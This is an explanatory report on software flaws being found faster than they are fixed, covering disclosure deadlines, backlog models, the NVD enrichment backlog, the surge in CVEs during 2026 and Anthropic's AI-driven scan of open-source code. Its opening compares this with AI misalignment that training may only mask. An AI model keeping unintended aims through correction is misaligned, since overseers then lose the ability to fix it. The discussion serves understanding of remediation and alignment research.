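# Software and hardware flaws found faster than they are fixed, and what this suggests about misaligned AI

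## How a flaw goes from found to fixed

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that someone could use to make a system do what it should not, such as show private files to a stranger. For most of the history of computing, finding flaws was slow, skilled work, and so few people could do it that the number of repairs stayed manageable. AI models that read code have changed this. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how about fifty organisations searched important software with the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. According to the report, the limit used to be how fast people could find flaws, and is now how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Several of the organisations told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

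Misalignment in AI models, like flaws in software and chips, may be easier to find than to fix. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or has a lasting tendency to act in ways they did not intend. Researchers can reveal misalignment by testing a model's behaviour, reading its written reasoning or inspecting its internal activity, but removing it is a separate job. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), which draws on computer security for ideas about AI, points to several studies in which further training may have bypassed a model's misbehaviour for a time without fully correcting it. People can dispute how far the comparison with security goes, and whether a developer that offers a model with known misalignment is like a company that runs unpatched software. Security has a long record of flaws and fixes, but understanding that record requires knowing how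 people repair a single flaw.

### One flaw, six stages

Imagine an open-source library, a piece of freely shared code, that photo apps and websites use to open image files. Each file begins with the picture's width and height. The library multiplies the two to work out how much memory to set aside, and it stores the answer as a 32-bit number, which cannot go above 4,294,967,295. An attacker makes a file that gives the size as 65,536 by 65,537. The true product, 4,295,032,832, is over the limit, so the count starts again from zero and ends at 65,536. The library sets aside room for only that many pixels, then copies in far more and overwrites the memory beyond that space, which may hold data that controls what the program does next.

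The bad multiplication is the vulnerability. A file that uses it to take control of someone's phone is an exploit, which is a working method of using a vulnerability. If attackers use the flaw before a fix exists, it is a zero-day. A patch is a change to software that removes the vulnerability. Here, it is a line that checks the product before the library sets memory aside. A mitigation makes the flaw harder to use but doesn't remove it, such as a website refusing very large pictures until the patch arrives.

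A researcher, perhaps with the help of an AI model, first **finds** the bad multiplication. Someone then has to **confirm** it, since some reports are wrong. This checking, which security workers call triage, means building a file that crashes the library and judging how serious the result is. The finder can do this or pay others to do it. Anthropic, for example, has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce what its models find. The researcher then **reports** the flaw privately to the library's maintainer, who looks after the project and accepts or writes its fixes, often as a volunteer. The day of this private report is day 0.

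The maintainer checks the report again, **writes the fix** and tests that ordinary large pictures still open. Google's flaw-finding team, Project Zero (2019), recalls several occasions when a first patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. On day 47 the maintainer **releases the fix** as a new version with a public notice. Everyone who uses the library then has to **install** it, which some people do that week and others never do. If a photo app contains the library, its developers must release their own update before phone owners can install the fix. In companies, the IT staff must find the affected machines.

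*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that helps finders and developers deal with one another, describes nearly the same steps but puts the report before the check on it. The order varies in practice. CERT/CC also points out that each party that receives a report may need to check it again, so a single flaw can take up several people's time. For the cases, remediation means the whole process from when a flaw is confirmed to when systems in use no longer have it.

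Along the way, the flaw usually gets a CVE number and a severity score. The number identifies its entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), an authorised body, often the developer, should assign the number whether or not a fix exists. The rules also treat a memory overrun that occurs only when a calculation overflows as one vulnerability, so the image library's two linked mistakes would get one CVE. The score runs from 0 to 10, with 7 to 8.9 rated high and 9 or above rated critical. It measures how bad the flaw is in itself. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that the score does not measure risk, which would also depend on whether attackers are using the flaw and what a given organisation has to lose.

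### Why finders set a deadline

Between the report and the release, the researcher and the maintainer try to keep the image flaw secret. For over a decade, Google's researchers let developers decide how long such secrecy lasted. Google's Project Zero team recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some reports never led to a fix. Delay does little harm if nobody else knows of the flaw, but the team kept seeing evidence that attackers found or bought the same flaws. It therefore began giving developers 90 days, after which the details became public even if no patch existed. This disclosure window gives a developer time to work and a reason to hurry, and 90 days became the usual length across the industry.

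Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If they met that deadline, it published the details 30 days after the patch came out, so that users had time to install the patch. The image library was patched on day 47, so Project Zero would have published the details on day 77. Vendors got seven days instead of 90 if attackers were already using the flaw.

The deadlines seem to have worked. By July 2025 Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and only 95 had become public without a patch. Developers therefore delivered in time, short extensions included, in 95.5 percent of cases. One developer responded 40 percent faster over seven years. However, these reports came from an expert team and numbered only a couple of hundred a year across many developers, so they were probably about as easy to handle as such reports can be.

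In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced within three days of each other that they would shorten the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Under *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), Project Zero publishes 90 days after a report, whether or not the flaw is patched, with no extra time for users to install a patch. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts the company's period from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Both give the same main reason, which is that if one AI model can find a flaw, someone else with a model may well find it too. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for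 a month while users install the patch doesn't protect anyone.

Anthropic gives developers more time for less severe flaws, but Silvanovich of Project Zero argues that severity affects only the damage a flaw can do, not whether attackers will find it. Both make exceptions in hard cases. Anthropic will negotiate the timing for flaws in critical infrastructure, and Project Zero once allowed 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

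With a 30-day window, the details of the image flaw would come out seventeen days before its patch. Project Zero used to answer this worry by noting that it published very few unfixed flaws and that attackers needed a lot of further work to use them. Neither point can be relied on now, because the team finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and models have made exploits easier to write. Project Zero chose a gradual schedule because developers told it that a sudden cut would expose users and push its reports ahead of more serious ones, and might lead some firms to stop trying to meet the deadline. A deadline can change which flaw a maintainer fixes first, but it doesn't give the maintainer more time to fix flaws.

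### Backlog as a queue

A backlog is the set of items that have entered a stage and not yet left it. If flaws arrive at rate *a* and people fix them at rate *f*, the backlog grows by *a* − *f* per unit of time. When *f* is larger than *a*, the backlog shrinks until it is empty, and then the fixers wait for new flaws to arrive.

Suppose a team receives 10 flaws a month and can fix 12, so it has no lasting backlog. AI models then raise discovery tenfold, to 100 a month, and the team uses models of its own to double its fixing to 24. The backlog grows by 76 a month and reaches 912 after a year, which would take 38 months to clear even if all discovery stopped. The team starts missing deadlines much sooner. Before the end of the first month, the queue passes 72 flaws, or three months' work, and from then on a new report that waits its turn will miss a 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline,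 new reports start missing it after about ten days.

The team can fix the worst flaws first. If 5 of every 100 are critical, it can fix all of those promptly and still fix 19 others a month. This works when few flaws are urgent, but the total number of unfixed flaws grows as fast as it would without prioritizing.

In practice, repair has several stages, each with its own queue, and speeding up one stage lengthens the queue at the next. Suppose 100 possible flaws arrive each month, all of them real, and people can confirm 30, patch 24 and install fixes for 20. The table shows how much each queue grows per month at those rates, then with faster confirming, and then with faster patching as well.

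| Monthly capacity (confirm / patch / install) | Awaiting confirmation | Awaiting a patch | Awaiting installation | All queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 24 / 20 | +70 | +6 | +4 | +80 |
| 100 / 24 / 20 | 0 | +76 | +4 | +80 |
| 100 / 90 / 20 | 0 | +10 | +70 | +80 |

Two large improvements leave the total unchanged because installing is the slowest stage throughout, but they do change who is at risk. Once a patch exists, careful users can protect themselves, which they couldn't do while the flaw was awaiting confirmation. But attackers can also learn about the flaw from the patch, so people who install it late may be worse off than before it existed.

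### A model in which hidden flaws run down and refill

The simple arithmetic treats the tenfold rise in discovery as permanent. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, a paper from June of that year, works with a stock of hidden flaws, *U*, that people both drain and refill:

*dU/dt* = *η* − *d* − *χ*

Here *η* is the rate at which new code and changed settings introduce flaws, *d* the rate at which people discover them, and *χ* the rate at which they disappear unnoticed, for example when a developer rewrites or retires old code. Discovery is proportional to the stock, so it slows as the stock shrinks. The backlog *B* follows *dB/dt* = *a* − min(*B*, *μ*), where *a* is the rate of discoveries that need action and *μ* is the most that fixers can handle.

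In these equations, the earlier team's program starts with 1,000 hidden flaws. Finders uncover 1 percent of them a month, which is 10, and developers add 10 new ones. AI then raises the share uncovered each month to 10 percent. Discovery jumps to 100 a month, as before, but the number of hidden flaws now falls towards 100, so discovery falls back towards 10 a month. If the team fixes 24 a month, the backlog peaks near 500 after about a year and a half and is gone in a little over five years. In the long run, discovery can only match the rate at which developers add flaws, however good the finders are. If developers added 30 a month, the team would never catch up. If they added none, the hidden flaws would eventually run out, which some people hope will happen with mature products such as the Firefox browser.

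Faghani's model also assumes that triage gets worse under load. Let *L* be the number of arrivals divided by the number that triage staff can handle. When *L* is above 1, triage quality is 1 / (1 + *γ*(*L* − 1)), where *γ* sets how sensitive the staff are to overload. With *γ* at 1 and four times the manageable load, quality drops to a quarter, and serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. Faster attackers add to the harm. If a repair takes 47 days and an exploit takes 40, users are exposed for 7 days. If AI makes exploit-writing four times as fast, the exploit takes 10 days and users are exposed for 37.

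Faghani simulated networks of 260 linked systems, with flaws discovered at one to ten times the starting rate. The backlog grew quickly once flaws arrived faster than they could be fixed. At eight times the starting rate, doubling fixing capacity left about 0.33 open flaws per system, compared with 0.88 when the only change was stronger barriers between systems. Faghani suggests that such barriers may reduce risk more than faster repair does in networks built around a few hubs, but the paper's own results for such a network show a lower risk score for doubled fixing capacity (0.66) than for barriers (0.83). Faghani made up the simulated systems and their rates, and describes the results as qualitative.

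Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, examined 2,000 reports from the Apache open-source projects and 2,000 from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. About 94 percent of the Apache reports and nearly all of Mozilla's joined queues in which work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Reports in these queues took about three times as long to resolve as those in shrinking queues, though the two kinds of queue may differ in other ways that affect the time taken. Most of the reports were of ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. Two Apache projects got their queues to shrink, and the median wait for critical items fell from 47 days to 15 in one and from 277 to 71 in the other.

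Fixing rates can also change a great deal. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) fitted a queue model to more than 4,000 open-source flaws from 2017 to 2024 and found that backlogs grew in some periods and shrank fast in others. By their estimate, the number of people at work stayed between 221 and 250, while their combined output varied almost ninefold. Treating *f* as constant is therefore a simplification, and a backlog that grows one year may not grow the next.

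Backlog figures from different sources can't be added together, because each counts something different. Faghani counts flaws that need action and have not had it. Stucke's queues hold open reports of every kind. Anthropic's public dashboard has separate counts for candidates, confirmed findings, reports, replies and patches, and some of the candidates will turn out to be false. The image flaw would also be counted differently in different places. On day 60 the maintainer has closed it, but the National Vulnerability Database may not have scored it yet, and a company with 3,000 unpatched laptops has it on its list 3,000 times.

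## The US vulnerability database that could not keep up

The CVE record for the image library's flaw might contain only a CVE number, a sentence about very large pictures and a link to the maintainer's notice. A company with 3,000 laptops needs more than that to decide what to do. The National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 2005, copies each new record within about an hour. Its analysts then add the missing details, a step NIST calls enrichment.

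The analysts give the flaw a severity score, name the type of weakness (here, a calculation that overflows) and collect links to references. They also list the affected products and versions in a format that computers can read. Security scanners compare this list with the software on each laptop. If the list marks the library as vulnerable up to version 2.3 and a laptop has version 2.2, the scanner raises an alert. Without the list, the scanner may miss the flaw even though the maintainer has already released a fix. The database had about 300,000 visitors a day in early 2026, according to figures NIST gave for the Department of Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), a report by the inspector general of NIST's parent department.

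### How the backlog formed

Until early 2024 the analysts mostly kept up. They worked for an outside contractor, which could not renew its contract because the contract was open only to small businesses and a larger company had bought the firm in January 2021. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but they had no replacement when the contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment nearly stopped. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had supplied about half of the database's funding the year before, also ended its support. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

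That May, NIST announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June, and about 2,900 more were arriving each month. The inspectors estimated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 a month to meet its deadline. By the end of 2025, it had never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the backlog had passed 27,000.

NIST (2026) reports that its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. But about 48,000 arrived, so the backlog grew by roughly 6,000. NIST attributed the growth to rising submissions, which increased 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier.

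### What the inspectors found

The number of flaws was only part of the problem. The inspectors found that NIST had no strategic plan for the database and set no new target date after it missed the first. Managers also gave the analysts other jobs, such as answering email. NIST had no time limit for describing flaws that attackers were already using, so the inspectors chose one weekday as reasonable. The analysts took longer than that for 34 percent of those flaws.

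Analysts spent about 80 percent of their time on two tasks, scoring severity and listing products. Much of the scoring was unnecessary because, by August 2025, nearly 80 percent of the organisations that submit CVEs were including a score, and CISA was scoring flaws that arrived without one. NIST decided in June 2025 to score only the flaws that nobody else had scored, but the inspectors still found duplicate scores in December. Product lists were harder to get elsewhere after CISA stopped making them in December 2024, partly because they took so long. NIST's analysts built them by hand, and software companies had to send an email to add a product to NIST's dictionary of names.

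CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, with the same contractor that NIST used. Until March 2025, NIST would not use CISA's results because NIST's system could not show who had produced them. In at least 21,000 cases by the end of 2025, both agencies had done the same task on the same flaw. This wasted about $200,000, a small sum next to the millions the database costs each year, but it also used up analysts' time while the queue grew.

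The inspectors doubted that NIST's scores were worth the effort. They assigned two of their own specialists to score each of 69 flaws, and the pairs agreed exactly on only 8. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score. The objection is fair because the test did not involve NIST's analysts. The test was also strict, since a difference on any one component of the score counted as disagreement.

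NIST accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations but disputed their account. Its lawyers said the law requires it to assign severity scores, and that its laboratory budget fell by about $20 million in the year CISA's money ended. They also said the contract had lapsed just as AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset of published CVEs, doesn't support this last point. It lists 2,658 new CVEs in December 2023 and 2,779 in February 2024, when enrichment stopped.

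The inspectors estimated that a fully trained team doing nothing but enrichment could have processed about 5,300 records a month. Such a team would have missed the September goal, but it would have cleared the 13,000 waiting records by about December 2024 and kept up for most of 2025. But from March 2026, more than 5,300 new CVEs appeared every month, and in November more than 17,000 did. Better management could probably have prevented the backlog of 2024 and 2025, but without much faster methods a new one would still have formed in 2026.

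### The rule of April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich (add details to) every CVE. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, telling a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there". NIST still adds every CVE to the database, but its analysts now give priority to some. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists three priority groups: flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used; flaws in software that the federal government uses; and flaws in critical software such as operating systems, web browsers and network protection. NIST labels the rest "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely scoring flaws that already have a score, and it rechecks a changed record only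 if the change matters to the details it added.

NIST would probably not describe the flaw in the image library unless federal agencies used the library, attackers were known to be exploiting the flaw, or something like a web browser depended on the library. NIST admitted that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE". Anyone can email NIST to ask for a description of a particular flaw, which it will schedule "as resources allow".

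NIST also moved all waiting records from before 1 March 2026 into "Not Scheduled". jericho.blog's *NVD Gives Up* (2026) compared the database's public dashboard on the days before and after the change. The number of records awaiting analysis fell overnight from 32,495 to 3,255, while "Not Scheduled" grew by about 29,000. A reader of the dashboard could easily mistake this reclassification for progress.

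The new rule did cut the analysts' workload. In *Two Months In*, Bos (2026) counted 13,441 CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June. NIST gave priority to 8,342 of them and had analysed 6,759. Bos published the count on the site of a company that sells enrichment, so he had a reason to stress the gaps, and some of the unanalysed records were only days old. NIST was analysing about 3,400 new records a month, close to its 2025 average. If the same share of CVEs had qualified in November, more than 10,000 would have needed analysis that month. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST was asking the public how to adapt the database to AI-driven research.

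A flaw can have a patch even if NIST has not described it. Linux developers have given CVE numbers to thousands of fixes that they had already made. But without a description, it is harder to choose what to fix first. The image library has a patch, but if NIST never describes the flaw, someone at the company has to read the maintainer's notice, find out which laptops have the library and decide whether patching it is more urgent than that week's other work. The company can also buy the details from a commercial service, but smaller organisations may not be able to afford one.

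Severity scores are easier to replace than product lists. By mid-2026 NIST's analysts had scored only about an eighth of new CVEs, down from over 90 percent in early 2024, according to Dror Poleg's data dashboard. Most of the rest still had a score from whoever reported the flaw. But reporters differ in skill and may have reasons to understate the severity of flaws in their own products, although the inspectors said NIST gave them no evidence of such bias. Some rules also still depend on NIST's scoring. Bos points out that companies selling cloud services to the US government under its approval programme, FedRAMP, must use NIST's score.

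### More than 100,000 CVEs in a year

The number of new CVEs rose much faster after April. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks exploited flaws, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. The table adds up Epoch AI's monthly figures.

| Year | CVEs published | Change on the year before |
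|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

November 2026 alone brought 17,223 reported vulnerabilities, more than the whole of 2020. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, had raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The total passed that figure in September.

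Counts differ slightly because some include records that the CVE Program later rejected. Publication dates are also unreliable. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reported the problem in November at MITRE, which maintains the CVE list. Published totals for 2025 differ by less than 1 percent, from Epoch AI's 47,801 to 48,185 in The Stack. Growth figures for 2020 to 2025 differ more, with a rise of 235 percent in Epoch AI's counts and 263 percent in NIST's figure for submissions.

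Changes in who assigns CVE numbers, and to what, matter more. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, published 4,313 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier. Its staff were numbering old advisories that had no CVE, which accounted for more than half of the total growth. In May, Gamblin concluded that the rise was "not a vulnerability explosion" and expected it to level off as GitHub ran out of old advisories. Instead, the monthly total tripled between April and November. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told reporters that AI-assisted searching was behind most of what the firm was seeing, although flaws found by Anthropic made up only about half a percent of the year's CVEs.

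The number of CVEs is only a rough count of the flaws people have found. jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026), first written for the security company Flashpoint, compares the more than 48,000 CVEs from 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that Flashpoint's own database, VulnDB, recorded that year. Researchers can get several CVEs for the same mistake, for instance by reporting it in near-identical copies of a hobby program, and nobody at MITRE checks. Linux developers assign CVEs to some bugs that may not be security flaws, reasoning that any bug might turn out to be one. Many flaws also have no CVE, including over 116,000 in VulnDB. A flaw still inside its disclosure window usually has no public record either, so the CVE total lags behind what people have found.

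The total number of CVEs is a poor measure of danger because attackers use very few of the flaws. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for the year, about 1.4 percent of the total. In the first half of the year, the number of published CVEs grew 45 percent on the previous six months, while the number of flaws known to be under attack grew 10 percent, according to VulnCheck figures in The Next Web. In Epoch AI's figures, the share of CVEs rated high or critical rose from 41 percent in 2025 to 48 percent in October and November 2026, but those ratings come mostly from the organisations that report the flaws.

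## Anthropic's scan of open-source software in 2026

Flaws found by Anthropic make up only about half a percent of the CVEs published in 2026, but its models have found far more than those CVEs cover. Most of the flaws its models have found are not yet fixed. Anthropic publishes how many have reached each stage between discovery and repair, so outsiders can see where they get stuck.

### Project Glasswing and the separate scan

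Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving its partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it kept from the public because it feared attackers would misuse it. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and it wanted the makers of important software to repair their code first. By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet services company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, including power, water and healthcare organisations. In October the company merged the project with another scheme that gave security workers access to its models, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

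The scan of open-source software is separate from Project Glasswing, although critics and reporters often call it Glasswing too. Anthropic runs the scan itself, using Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and by May it had covered more than 1,000 projects that much of the internet depends on. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source scan. Some Glasswing partners, such as Mozilla, have published their own figures, but Anthropic's counts do not include flaws that partners find in their own software and patch quietly.

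The scan first produces candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws that a model identifies. Anthropic can pass a candidate to one of the six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic can also send candidates straight to the maintainer without this check, often because the maintainer has asked for all of them. Direct reports arrive sooner, but some are wrong, and the maintainer has to triage them.

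### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic last updated its counts on 2 November 2026, and they were still current on 30 November, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) cited them. The table compares the 2 November counts with the first ones, from 22 May (164 days earlier), which Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives in full.

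| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per day | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91.1 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27.3 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26.1 | 94% of reviewed |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 8.5 | 31% of confirmed |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 12.8 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21.3 | |
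| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13.3 | 71% of reports |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 | 3.2 | 12% of reports |

The firms had looked at about one candidate in six and found that nearly all were real. They choose the most serious-looking candidates first, so a smaller share of the other 31,590 may be real. Of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, Anthropic had reported fewer than a third by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or had already been reported by someone else, but Anthropic says many are real and that it has not had the capacity to report them.

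The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers were patching about 3. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws even if the reports stopped, assuming every one needs a patch.

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and it does limit the flow of reports. The models produced more than three candidates for each one that the firms reviewed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at the pace of its first two months. The estimate appears in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the first of several audits.

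Faster reporting does not seem to have produced faster patching. A later audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gives figures from late August that imply about 2,300 reports and 421 patches by then. Reports had been going out at about 7 a day since May. Over the next ten weeks Anthropic sent about 41 a day, many of them without review, but new patches stayed at about 3 a day. Some patches for the newest reports were probably still on the way, but the result matches what the earlier arithmetic of linked queues predicts. When Anthropic let reports skip the slow review stage, the backlog moved to the maintainers, who were even slower.

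### Why the patched share is hard to read

The age of the reports explains only part of the gap between reports and patches. Going by the August figures, more than half of the 5,087 reports were less than ten weeks old in November, so their maintainers still had time left in the 90-day window. But the 1,596 reports from before 22 May were more than five months old by then. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, nearly 1,000 would have had none, or fewer if Anthropic has since struck some off as duplicates or mistakes. In its announcement of 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline and that it had not published them. It gave the maintainers 30 more days.

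Anthropic also misses some patches. A maintainer can fix a flaw without publishing a security notice, and Anthropic then has to find the change by searching the project's code with Claude. But it counts any patch released after its report, whether or not the maintainer replied, so the count may include some unrelated fixes. A counted patch may not have reached users' machines.

The total number of reports also changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings, and that Anthropic stopped counting the duplicates in November. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but the November count is 3,225. The difference is close to the 1,654 entries that Anthropic now marks as duplicates, so perhaps a third of the unreviewed reports were repeats.

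Removing the duplicates makes sense, because one patch fixes a flaw however many times a model has reported it. But it also makes progress look faster. With the duplicates included, the patched share would be about 9 percent instead of 12. The May total probably contained duplicates too, so the share was probably higher than 6 percent then and has probably less than doubled since.

Some reports will never lead to a patch. A maintainer may agree that a bug is real but decline to fix it, for instance because attackers could not normally reach that part of the code. Anthropic counts these "won't fix" cases as valid findings. Other reports are wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked 63 percent of all the reports sent by November.

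The evidence on how many of the unreviewed findings are wrong is mixed. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which professional testers examined 97 of them. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. However, the test covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 of the unreviewed reports they had received. By 9 November they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. Across all projects, maintainers have probably patched more than 12 percent of the distinct flaws worth fixing, but the published counts do not show how much more.

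### How a two-week patch fits with a 12 percent share

In May Anthropic reported that high or critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The figures are consistent because the average covers only flaws that have a patch. Suppose a maintainer receives ten reports on one day, patches two of the flaws after 10 and 18 days, and has patched none of the others by day 60. The average time to patch is 14 days, although 80 percent of the flaws are still open. The average was also bound to be short because the scan was only a few months old, so slow repairs had not had time to finish.

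By November Anthropic had sent 680 projects an average of 7.5 reports each. A volunteer who fixed the flaws one at a time and took two weeks over each would need 15 weeks. That is longer than the 90-day window and more than three times the 30 days that Anthropic will allow for serious flaws from January. In practice people work on several fixes at once, and minor flaws may take less effort, but some projects receive far more than seven reports.

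Maintainers seem to deal with the worst flaws first. As of May, they had patched 14 percent of the high and critical flaws and only about 2 percent of the others. A low overall share of patched flaws is less alarming if most of the unpatched ones are minor. Anthropic's headline counts for November do not include this split, but readers can filter them by severity.

Organisations repaired flaws much faster when they found them in their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for companies, its customers used a Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. That is thirty times the rate for the open-source scan. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private reporting. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues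 in its own systems. Neither figure comes with the number of flaws found, so the share that was fixed is unknown.

Cornelißen runs a smaller open-source scan that has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. It averages 8 reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's scan. Cornelißen attributes the higher fix rate to checking, since every report included evidence that the maintainer could reproduce. This is plausible, but the figures are Cornelißen's own, and 15 projects may have been easier to choose well than Anthropic's 680.

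### Maintainers ask for fewer reports

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people. The share of Anthropic's reports that got a reply fell from 91 percent in May to 71 percent in November, and the number without a reply rose from 145 to 1,452. Some of the newer reports may have been too recent to have received a reply.

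Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. The company includes a suggested patch where it can, and it is working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. According to the policy, Anthropic's reports generally describe findings that a human researcher has confirmed. That seems hard to reconcile with the counts, in which unreviewed reports outnumber reviewed ones by almost two to one.

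In October, Anthropic made the unreviewed route a regular service. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which scans a project periodically and sends the results to its maintainers without human review. Maintainers have to apply for the service, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it only for projects that already keep up with their verified high and critical reports. Unreviewed findings have no fixed publication deadline, which puts less pressure on maintainers but also removes a reason to fix the flaws quickly.

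Some maintainers welcome unchecked reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found reports with a working exploit especially useful because an engineer can verify them at once. A well-staffed project can gain from receiving more reports than a firm would have had time to check. For a project with one overworked volunteer, the extra reports would only lengthen the backlog, which is presumably why Anthropic made them optional.

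### VulnCheck's audits

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Naming an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so each entry begins as a date and a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic adds the severity and status after it reports the flaw, and the project's name only when the disclosure window closes. Until then, outsiders can't check whether the flaw is real.

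Garrity's audits compare this ledger with Anthropic's headline numbers and have found gaps. In June the ledger marked only 27 flaws as fixed, while the headline count was 97 patches, and Anthropic had not updated the ledger for nearly three weeks. The ledger also left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only CVE Anthropic had named when it launched Glasswing. Anthropic had not disclosed ten flaws that were past the 90-day deadline. It has since added the FreeBSD flaw and published details of many more findings. It responded to the complaint about overdue flaws only in November, when it set a date for publishing the serious ones.

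VulnCheck's 9 November audit, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 fixed flaws among 37,966 findings. It noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the same figures and received no reply from Anthropic before publication.

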